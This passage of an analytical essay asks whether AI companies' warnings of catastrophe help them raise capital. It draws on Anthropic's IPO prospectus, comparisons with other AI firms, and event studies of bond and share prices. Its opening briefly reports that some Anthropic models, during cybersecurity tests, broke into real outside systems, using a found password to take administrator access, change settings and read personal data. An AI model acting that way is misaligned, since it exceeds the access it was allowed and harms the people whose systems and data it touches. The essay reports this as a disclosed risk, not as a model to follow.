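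Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

These incidents are embarrassing, but leaving them out would have been legally risky. US courts have let shareholders sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. This probably explains wording such as Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

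Most of the warnings end with possible damage to Anthropic's business, because risk factors are meant to tell investors what could hurt the company. If models improve faster than safeguards, there could be accidents, regulation and harm to the company's reputation. An accident involving another company's AI could also cause a public backlash against the whole industry. In the earlier valuation formula, such warnings raise d (catastrophe) or r (losses to the state).

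Anthropic also listed risks from its own caution. It told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which followed its refusal to allow some military uses of its models, could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. It said customers might delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also includes possible nationalisation among the political risks that stood out in the filing.

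Anthropic might also compromise on safety to compete. It acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills expects pressure from public shareholders to worsen this conflict. A shareholder who cares only about money might instead worry that Anthropic would hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous.

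### Growth, and AI that improves AI

The introduction to the prospectus is much more optimistic. Anthropic wrote there that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. It expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and to have a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did.

In their letter to shareholders, the founders write that AI harnesses "cognition itself" and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". This reverses Ng's inference from danger to power, because the founders state outright that AI is powerful and present the danger as a consequence. A reader who believed them would already have a reason to buy before reaching the danger.

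Anthropic could also point to its revenue, which rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A report from The Register, collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), explained that $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss was an accounting adjustment caused by its rising valuation. The operating loss was only $693 million. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the S-1 to add another quarter, which brought revenue for the first nine months of the year to $33.24 billion.

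In the same amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The company already uses Claude to write more than 90 per cent of its code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds better AI still.

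The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the statement on internal measurements and on what it expected from its next models, and did not think any existing model had reached that threshold. Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed a large acceleration in its research only afterward. It also said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became possible.

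IT之家 notes that sceptics suspect this is a sales pitch, since a prospectus promotes a company as well as disclosing information about it. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while "boasting to prospective investors" that it is a competitive advantage.

The suspicion is reasonable, because the passage is close to a near-AGI claim and Anthropic published it just over two weeks before pricing the shares. But if Anthropic had measurements suggesting that its research was about to speed up beyond its control, it could hardly have withheld them from prospective buyers. The passage's inclusion therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic was boasting or complying with the law.

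Tegmark accuses Anthropic of promoting speed to investors while keeping its talk of extinction for the public. If he is right, Anthropic did not think talk of extinction would attract investors, so his accusation also supports a narrower conclusion than the critics' theory.

### Extreme by one standard, timid by another

Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history "to go to such existential extremes" in its risk factors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the disclosures as "unusually exhaustive".

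The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction from AI very seriously, thought Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" in the same document (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats its models' misbehaviour mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

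Both descriptions are fair. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, none of which told investors that their industry might end humanity. Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's own staff say, and "Concerns have been raised" is very mild when Amodei himself puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

Mowshowitz's reading counts against the view that Anthropic uses fear to raise money. The IPO was the largest sale of shares in history, so if executives believed that frightening investors would raise the price, they had a strong reason to do it then. But they chose milder language than they use in essays and interviews. That fits the report from June that bankers wanted the fear toned down before the listings. Lawyers might have insisted on the same wording for their own reasons, though, so the milder language doesn't prove that Anthropic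 expected fear to lower the price.

Anthropic treated restraint similarly. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow frontier AI development. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Investors therefore had little reason to fear that Anthropic would give up sales by slowing down while its competitors did not.

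SpaceX's filing is a useful comparison because it covers xAI as well as rockets and satellites. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in a document of more than 250 pages, or about 15 per cent at most. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go to such extremes, SpaceX did not do so when it sold shares in a frontier AI company five months earlier.

SpaceX's shares still sold very well. They were priced at $135, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, and rose 19 per cent on the first day, according to Ro (2026), in *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*. The valuation and the first-day rise were both higher than Anthropic's. SpaceX's other businesses make it impossible to isolate the effect of the warnings, but the comparison gives no sign that a company needs such warnings to attract enormous demand for its shares.

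### The sale

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the company priced them at $83 on 18 November. Raising $81.3 billion at that price meant selling about 980 million shares, so the $5 above the top of the range brought in roughly $4.9 billion.

The shares first traded the next morning at $111.50, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and reached $115.10 before closing at $97.17. Anthropic would have raised about $13.9 billion more by selling the same shares at the closing price. Still, the first-day rise was unremarkable. Ro cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's figure of about 19 per cent for the average IPO.

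The price then moved a great deal in two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Against the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, high during the day | $123.18 | +48% |

The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December high comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

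Anyone who bought at the first trade and sold at the low lost a third of their money. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, noted that the shares slid while other AI companies surged, and pointed to the company's governance and the supply of shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1 per cent of shareholders' votes, and a separate trust will appoint most of the board. By early December, investors had become optimistic. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, described favourable forecasts from analysts and price models, but warned that sales by insiders could still push the price down.

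The shares rose 67 per cent from their low to their December high. Buyers could read the same risk factors on both days, so something else must account for most of the rise.

### Why the demand doesn't settle the question

After weeks of headlines about human extinction, investors ordered enough shares to push the price above its range. The warnings didn't deter enough of them to make the sale fail. The sale doesn't show whether the warnings attracted anyone, because Anthropic never offered the same shares without them.

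If the talk of existential risk lowered the offer price by 5 per cent, the shares would have sold for about $87 without it, and Anthropic would have raised some $4.3 billion more. If the talk instead increased the price by 5 per cent, the shares would have sold for about $79 without it. That is still above the range, and the $77 billion raised would still have beaten SpaceX's record. An observer would therefore have seen the same successful IPO whether the warnings cost Anthropic billions or earned it billions.

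The warnings were also already known by the time anyone could buy the shares. Reuters had seen the prospectus in September, and Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, wrote that most of what got attention in October had leaked weeks before. Investors who cared about Amodei's odds of catastrophe had known them even longer. If the danger affected what investors would pay, much of the effect may have come before the S-1 was published, and we can't measure that part from the offer price or the first day's trading.

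Ro gives one reason why investors might disregard the danger. Like Berezin, who advised investors to hold shares despite the risk of nuclear war, he would not sell because of extinction risk alone. A warning could attract such an investor as well as a boast could, but only if it also convinced them that the technology was more powerful than they had thought. Ro doesn't say that the warning convinced him of anything, and he writes that a company's valuation depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn.

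Kedrosky's notes are similar. He listed five points he thought investors had missed or mispriced, and none is about catastrophe. They concern the durability of Anthropic's growth, its shareholders' lack of control, and its interest income. Anthropic earned more in interest on its $112 billion of cash than it lost on its operations, so he called it a bank with "a money-losing AI side gig".

By contrast, John Gruber (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to "a godlike super intelligence", a belief he compares to waiting for the rapture. If he is right, the IPO is very strong evidence that near-AGI claims can raise money. But he wrote in September, before Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of roughly $17 billion, and a buyer could expect revenue to keep growing quickly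 without believing that a godlike superintelligence was near.

One small piece of evidence suggests that investors were watching the revenue. The third-quarter figure, which came out in October, was 45 per cent higher than the previous quarter's, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz reports that the company's value on prediction markets, where people were betting on it before it listed, fell by about 4 per cent, or around $60 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The S-1 appeared in the same week, so some of the fall could have been a reaction to the risk factors, but Mowshowitz attributes it to the slower growth.

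## Companies that raised large sums without warning of catastrophe

Nobody knows what Anthropic's shares would have sold for without the warnings in its prospectus. But other AI companies have sold shares without such warnings. If warnings were necessary for raising large sums, those companies should have struggled to raise them.

The table gives a recent funding round or listing for nine companies that don't warn of catastrophe, followed by three mixed cases. "None reported" means accounts of the company's fundraising mention no such statement.

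| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Revenue | Near-AGI claims? | Catastrophe warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | €3 billion, September 2026 | Over €21 billion | Not published | No | None reported |
| Cohere | Up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion), October 2026 | C$35.7 billion (about $25.5 billion) | Growth rate only | None reported | No |
| Databricks | Over $4 billion, December 2025 | $134 billion | Run rate over $4.8 billion | No, its chief executive thinks AGI is already here | None reported |
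| CoreWeave | $1.5 billion, March 2025 listing | About $23 billion | $1.9 billion in 2024 | None reported | None reported |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | $3.5 billion before the new money | None | No | No |
| Anysphere | $2.3 billion, November 2025 | $29.3 billion | Run rate over $1 billion | None reported | None reported |
| Z.ai | $5 billion, September 2026 | About $66 billion | Run rate $1.6 billion, August 2026 | None reported | None reported |
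| MiniMax | About $620 million, January 2026 listing | About $6.5 billion | Run rate over $800 million, August 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Moonshot | $3.5 billion, July 2026 | $35 billion | Run rate over $300 million, June 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $75 billion, June 2026 listing | $1.77 trillion | Includes rockets and satellites | Yes | Yes, from Musk |
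| Meta | Mostly its own profits | – | Mostly advertising | Yes | Mild |
| Google | Mostly its own profits | – | Mostly advertising | Borderline | Yes, from the head of its AI laboratory |

Eight companies in the table raised billions without warning of catastrophe, and MiniMax raised a smaller sum without doing so. Even one company raising billions this way would show that AI companies don't need such warnings to raise that much.

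A company with a "no" may still acknowledge some danger. Mistral, Cohere and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set limits on severe risks from their models. But signing a government's document alongside a dozen other companies is a much weaker warning than telling investors that the product might kill people.

### Mistral and Cohere sell independence

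Mistral, a French company, trains open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its announcement of the €3 billion round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, mentions neither AGI nor extinction. According to the announcement, organisations now want to use AI "without surrendering control over the infrastructure and intelligence loop". It lists large customers, including Airbus and HSBC, but gives no revenue figure. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God" and that he was an atheist.

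Cohere, based in Toronto, sells AI systems to banks, telecoms companies and governments. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere's recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026 and that it had 300 customers. Cohere's valuation of itself at C$35.7 billion is consistent with Bloomberg's figure of US$20.5 billion, which leaves out the new money that would add as much as US$5 billion.

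Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has long argued against talk of extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought such fears were overblown and distracted people from "real risks with this technology". *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he was still challenging doomsday predictions at a conference in September 2026. That month, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused the dominant American companies of using fear to form a cartel that would write the rules for everyone else.

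In the same essay, Gomez writes that he does "not downplay the risks" and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. He worries about disruption to banks and infrastructure, which falls short of a catastrophe warning as defined here.

He also presents Cohere as the sober choice. In December 2025 he told reporters that the AI bubble had a right and a wrong side, and that Cohere was on "the right side" (Jones, 2025, *Cohere on ‘the right side’ of the AI bubble, CEO says*). That might attract investors who think talk of AGI is exaggerated.

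Yet Cohere does appeal to a kind of fear, that of depending on a handful of AI companies. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, Gomez (2026) described the choice facing rich democracies as "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". Such dependence was also a theme of his interview in Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026).

This fear seems to have brought in money. The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere, nearly a quarter of the full round. At the announcement, Prime Minister Mark Carney complained that the most powerful systems belonged to very few companies in very few countries. Dina reports that in return for the investment, Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030.

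Mistral and Cohere therefore show that a company can raise billions without warning of catastrophe, but not that it can do so without appealing to fear. Fear of depending on a foreign supplier is much more useful for selling shares than fear of catastrophe, because the company can sell an alternative to that supplier.

### Software, computing and a scientist without a product

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing companies' data, and Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool for writing code with AI. Both had large revenues when they raised money, so they had little need to talk to investors about superintelligence. Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, has argued that AGI already exists by the standards people used to apply and that Silicon Valley keeps changing the definition. I have marked this as a "no" for near-AGI claims because a company that says AGI is near is promising investors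 something they don't yet have, while Ghodsi makes AGI sound rather ordinary.

CoreWeave rents out data centres full of AI chips, and its prospectus called it "the AI Hyperscaler". It is a harder case because it can benefit from its customers' predictions of AGI without making any itself. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave, which OpenAI could pay for only by raising more money or selling far more of its products.

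In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. CoreWeave and Nvidia would lose the spending they depend on. So if OpenAI's statements about AGI help it raise capital, some of that capital ends up with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's own silence about AGI is weaker evidence than it appears that such statements don't bring in money.

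AMI Labs is a more useful example because it had no revenue. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, founded it after leaving Meta. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, won't reach human-level intelligence. AMI Labs is instead building "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. In 2024, LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S."

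AMI Labs is close to the comparison case that Safe Superintelligence lacked. Neither company had a product, and they raised money on nearly the same terms, although Safe Superintelligence's name alludes to the danger of AI and AMI Labs' founder thinks that danger is nonsense. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, including the new money, while Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in its first round at a reported $5 billion.

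I wouldn't read much into the remaining half a billion dollars. The rounds were eighteen months apart, and Sutskever also told investors that superintelligence was "within reach", which LeCun did not. If anything, a claim like that should have given Safe Superintelligence a much larger advantage than it got in its first round. (Its second round, at $32 billion, was another matter.)

### Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot

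The Chinese developers are the best evidence in the table that a company can raise money with a good model alone. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, was worth about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $20 billion in May 2026, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. In July it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

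Moonshot had been looking for $1 billion to $2 billion. After K3, it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers to save computing power for existing ones.

By September, Moonshot had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong and was seeking more private money at a $50 billion valuation. It hoped to raise $3 billion in the listing, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Both this account and LatePost's discuss models, customers and the cost of computing, and neither mentions AGI or catastrophe.

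Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai was worth about $6.6 billion at its offer price and $66 billion by early September. Its revenue for the first half of the year was 954 million yuan, or about $140 million, but its reported run rate reached $1.6 billion in August. If that figure is August's revenue times twelve, Z.ai made nearly as much revenue that month as in the whole first half. MiniMax had revenue of $117 million in the first half and reported a run rate of more than $800 million in August.

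These run rates call for some caution because, as LatePost points out, Z.ai and MiniMax haven't clearly explained whether they use "ARR" to mean recurring subscription revenue or a run rate, which can include one-off projects.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown, and Altman and other AI leaders backed him. Roytburg notes that Z.ai raised its $5 billion that same weekend, by selling new shares and convertible bonds (loans that the lender can exchange for shares). Investors may have liked Z.ai better because its American rivals were talking about slowing down. But the timing was probably a coincidence, because bankers usually prepare such a sale well in advance.

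Revenue doesn't explain every Chinese valuation. DeepSeek, whose cheap models startled American investors in early 2025, had revenue of about 475 million yuan (roughly $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information, relayed by LatePost. China Money Network put its valuation at around $74 billion, about 600 times its annualized revenue. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's goal, so belief in AGI could account for some of that price. So could the quality of its models and the hope that China's best-known AI company will one day charge more for them.

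### Musk warned for years and raised $75 billion

SpaceX belongs in the "yes" column for both questions and is the critics' largest example. Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, and the next month he predicted AI smarter than any human within about two years. His AI company, xAI, raised $6 billion that May. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and sold $75 billion of shares to the public in June.

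Musk founded xAI nine years after the remark about the demon, so he can't have begun warning in order to sell its shares. The warnings may still have helped him later, when he presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. That pitch makes sense only to someone who thinks the other companies are dangerous. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

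But it is hard to tell what effect any of this had on the $75 billion. SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. If investors in June valued the two parts in the same proportion, they paid about $15 billion for AI and $60 billion for rockets and satellites. Many of them had also watched Musk build two very valuable companies before xAI existed, and might have backed him in almost anything. Investors who relied on SpaceX's prospectus also got a milder account of the danger than Musk gives in interviews.

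Some demand for share offerings this large has little to do with what anybody says. Axios expected most large institutions to "effectively index Big AI's circular economy", buying shares in every leading company instead of trying to pick the winner. It also pointed to new rules on when stock indexes admit newly listed companies. A fund that tracks an index has to buy the shares in it, even if a company's chief executive thinks the company might contribute to human extinction.

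### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". He acknowledged that it would raise "novel safety concerns", but mostly described a personal assistant that would help people pursue their own goals. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 extinction statement and has estimated that AGI will arrive around 2030, which barely counts as a near-AGI claim.

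Neither Meta nor Google is a good test, because both pay for most of their AI work with advertising profits. Meta also sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Google plans to raise $80 billion for AI, which is more than SpaceX's offering. But a lender to Meta would gain nothing extra from AGI and mainly needs to know that Meta's advertising income will continue.

Zuckerberg's statements may matter more to Meta's shareholders, who could otherwise object to how much he spends. But he doesn't need their permission, because his special shares give him a majority of the votes.

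### Loud warnings and little money

Warnings of AI catastrophe do not seem to attract large sums by themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, is among the organisations that warn most loudly. Its leaders published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that winter it set out to raise $6 million. Anthropic raised more than 13,000 times that amount in its IPO.

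That comparison isn't quite fair to the critics, because the institute has no shares to sell and doesn't want anyone to build the technology. Conjecture, a London start-up, is a fairer test because it takes investment and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, has warned of extinction as insistently as anyone in the industry. Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million by mid-2023. Mistral raised €105 million that June, when it was a month old and had no product.

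The exception is a 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, far more than OpenAI got from Musk, which shows that worry about catastrophe can lead someone to give a very large sum. But Buterin expected no financial return, so his gift is more like the donations that started OpenAI than the investments that made it large.

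### Why the largest sums went to companies whose leaders warn

Critics can point out that the nine companies in the table that don't warn of catastrophe raised less than $30 billion between them in the rounds listed. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, all led by people who have warned of catastrophe, together raised about $278 billion in 2026, in one transaction each. No company in the comparison has raised $50 billion without either such a leader or a large older business to pay for its AI work.

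Warnings could have caused this, but a belief that AI would soon become enormously powerful explains it at least as well. Someone who held that belief in 2015 or 2021 had reason both to worry about AI and to spend early on very large models. Those models attracted customers, and training the next ones required more money than Cohere or Mistral could use. The belief would then have led to both the warnings and the fundraising, even if no investor paid more because of a warning.

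The pattern also disappears when valuations are compared with revenue. Anthropic had about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so its IPO valuation was about 22 times revenue. The multiple was roughly 28 for Databricks, 29 for Anysphere and 41 for Z.ai. Investors paid at least as much for each dollar of revenue at these companies, which don't warn of catastrophe. Small companies that are growing quickly usually get higher multiples, and the figures come from different months, so this isn't evidence that warnings lower a company's valuation, but it gives no sign that they raise it either.

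A fair test would compare companies that differ only in whether they warn of catastrophe, but these companies differ in almost everything else. Z.ai sells in a market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models, Databricks is more than a decade old, and CoreWeave doesn't train frontier models. If warning raised or lowered a company's valuation by 10 per cent, differences this large would hide the effect.

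The companies also aren't independent of one another. Andreessen Horowitz backed both Safe Superintelligence and Mistral, and Nvidia has invested in both Mistral and Cohere, so investors who hear one company's warnings often buy shares in another. Gomez published his essay about the cartel the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and announced Cohere's funding round less than seven weeks later. If warnings from American companies helped convince the Canadian government that it needed its own AI company, Cohere profited from warnings it rejects. Comparing companies that warn with those that don't would miss that effect.

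## How share and bond prices respond to new models and AGI claims

An event study compares the price of a share or bond just before and just after a piece of news, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing very different companies.

### How an event study works

As in the study of dotcom names, the aim is to find the abnormal return. Researchers usually take an earlier stretch of ordinary trading, often most of a year, and estimate how much the share moves when the market does:

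abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b is how strongly the share follows the market, and a is its usual daily drift. Suppose a chipmaker's share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market and has no drift of its own, and an AI company releases a new model on Monday morning.

| Day | Market | Share | Expected | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1% | +4% | +1.5% | +2.5% |
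| Tuesday | −2% | −1% | −3% | +2% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 4.5 per cent, although the share rose only about 3 per cent. One result like this could easily be luck, so researchers average over many events. They also repeat the calculation for random "placebo" dates to see how often chance alone produces a return as large.

The method measures only how prices respond to news that investors didn't expect. If they already expect a model, its release may not move prices, however valuable they think it is. Leaks cause a similar problem, because part of the price move then happens before the official date. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions but also includes more unrelated news. AI companies also now release models so often that the windows overlap.

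Anthropic's shares haven't traded for long enough to establish how they normally move, and OpenAI is still private. The studies below therefore use government bonds and other companies' shares. They can show what investors believe about AI, but not how a model's release affected the value of the company that made it.

### Bond yields around new models

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because news leaked, as outside experts had early access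 to some of the models.

The strength of this evidence depends on the window. A result this strong would turn up by chance about 4 times in 100 with a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release. With 30 days on each side, the figure is about 13 in 100, which is too high for most economists. A second test, which slides the whole series of bond yields backwards and forwards against the release dates, gave weaker results for both windows.

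Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for AGI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. This is the best evidence in these studies that news of faster progress towards AGI moves prices, though the news was the release of a working model that anyone could try.

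The fall in yields is puzzling because, as explained earlier, yields should have risen if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. In a simple model, a fall of this size means that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 3 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

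A change in fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. As described earlier, the chance of extinction cancels out of price ratios, but the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also changed around the time of the releases, at least for long maturities.

Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI. Its profits might go mostly to rich people, who save much of what they earn and would put some of it into bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, suggests that bond buyers expect AI to improve the government's finances, because faster growth brings in more tax while spending hardly changes. The paper estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year could lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. On those figures, investors would have to raise their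 forecasts of annual growth by only about 0.014 points to explain a 0.1-point fall in yields.

This would be more convincing if investors had also come to see the US government as less likely to default. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against a default around the releases.

### Open models push yields the other way

Most of the models in that study were closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and charges for access. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models such as Mistral's, for a sample of 24 closed releases and 23 open ones.

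Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

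Forecasts of AGI shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases, yet yields moved in opposite directions, which makes it harder to believe that bond investors were reacting only to the approach of AGI. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between stronger and weaker models, or between releases that brought the AGI forecast closer and those that pushed it back. The last result doesn't quite contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because the effects of open and closed releases could cancel out within each group, and his estimates for each combination of release type and forecast direction were extremely imprecise.

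Investors may care about who will profit from the technology. They may expect a few companies to collect the gains from a better closed model, but expect a better open model to spread the gains more widely and perhaps lead many more firms to borrow money to build their own systems. That borrowing would push yields up. Björkegren also allows that investors might think open models carry more existential risk, which would have the same effect. His data can't separate these explanations, or rule out that open and closed releases happened to coincide with different economic news.

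### Shares that move with AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 models and handles roughly 2 per cent of the world's AI use. They then measured how closely each American company's share price had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, and compared the fifth of companies that followed it most closely with the fifth that followed it least.

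For 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the first group beat the second by 1.7 per cent between the release day and the fifth trading day after it. The gap was 0.9 per cent after adjusting for other things known to affect share returns, such as company size and recent performance. For 36 releases by other developers, the gap was 1 per cent before adjustment and 0.25 per cent after.

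The apparently stronger response to frontier releases could well be due to chance. The two adjusted figures differ by about 0.7 percentage points, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.6 points on that difference. The grouping is also by developer rather than quality, so it counts xAI's Grok 4 as a non-frontier model and a cheaper version of Meta's Llama as a frontier one.

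Borri and his co-authors also checked whether their measure of AI use simply reflected excitement about AI. Google searches for "artificial intelligence" explained less than 3 per cent of its weekly variation. With that part removed, the most exposed companies still beat the least exposed by 0.58 per cent a week, down from 0.60 per cent. Searches are only a rough measure of hype, and the test doesn't cover what executives said. But if publicity had been driving these returns, removing the search-related part should have made more difference.

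Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may have revised their views about which companies AI will help and which it will replace, or may have wanted a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to a new technology. More than half of the weekly gap remained when the researchers left out weeks with frontier releases, so new models can't explain all of it. The companies that gained weren't mainly AI developers. AppLovin, which helps app makers advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while the average for high-technology companies was close to zero.

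### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones and was much cheaper to use. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January. The company lost a record $589 billion in market value, according to a news report that Björkegren cites.

Investors had been able to try the model for a week before they sold, so the measured effect depends heavily on the window chosen. US markets were closed on the 20th for a public holiday, so a two-day window would have started on the 21st and missed the fall. A window that ran to the fifth trading day after the release would have included it.

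The usual explanation is that DeepSeek's low costs made investors doubt that AI companies would need to buy so many expensive chips. If so, a better model was bad news for the company that had profited most from the AI boom. In the earlier formula, such a release might raise p, the chance of transformative AI, but lower V₁, the value of success to a particular company. Ng's mechanism doesn't account for who will own the profits.

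A single dramatic case can also mislead. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares mostly moved around model releases as they did around placebo dates. (Their main sample doesn't include DeepSeek.)

### Anthropic's tools and the software sell-off

Shares in software companies fell for much of early 2026. One of the sharpest drops came at the start of February, after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal and other office work. By 9 April, the S&P 500's software and services index had lost 25.5 per cent since the start of the year, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026). The article describes AI tools as a possible "existential threat" to the software industry. Investors feared that customers would stop paying for software if an AI agent could do the same job.

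Shares in cybersecurity companies also fell after Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for weaknesses, on 20 February. Selling began within minutes, according to a market report on the trading platform Webull. CrowdStrike lost nearly 17 per cent over four days, its worst four-day fall since 2022, and Okta lost 13 per cent. A fund that tracks the sector was already in its seventh straight week of losses, so investors had been worried before the announcement.

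Both events were product launches. They suggest that investors can take an AI company's capability claims very seriously without any talk of catastrophe.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 combined a capability claim with a warning and restricted access. This makes it a good case for checking whether a warning of danger affects prices beyond the effect of the capability claim.

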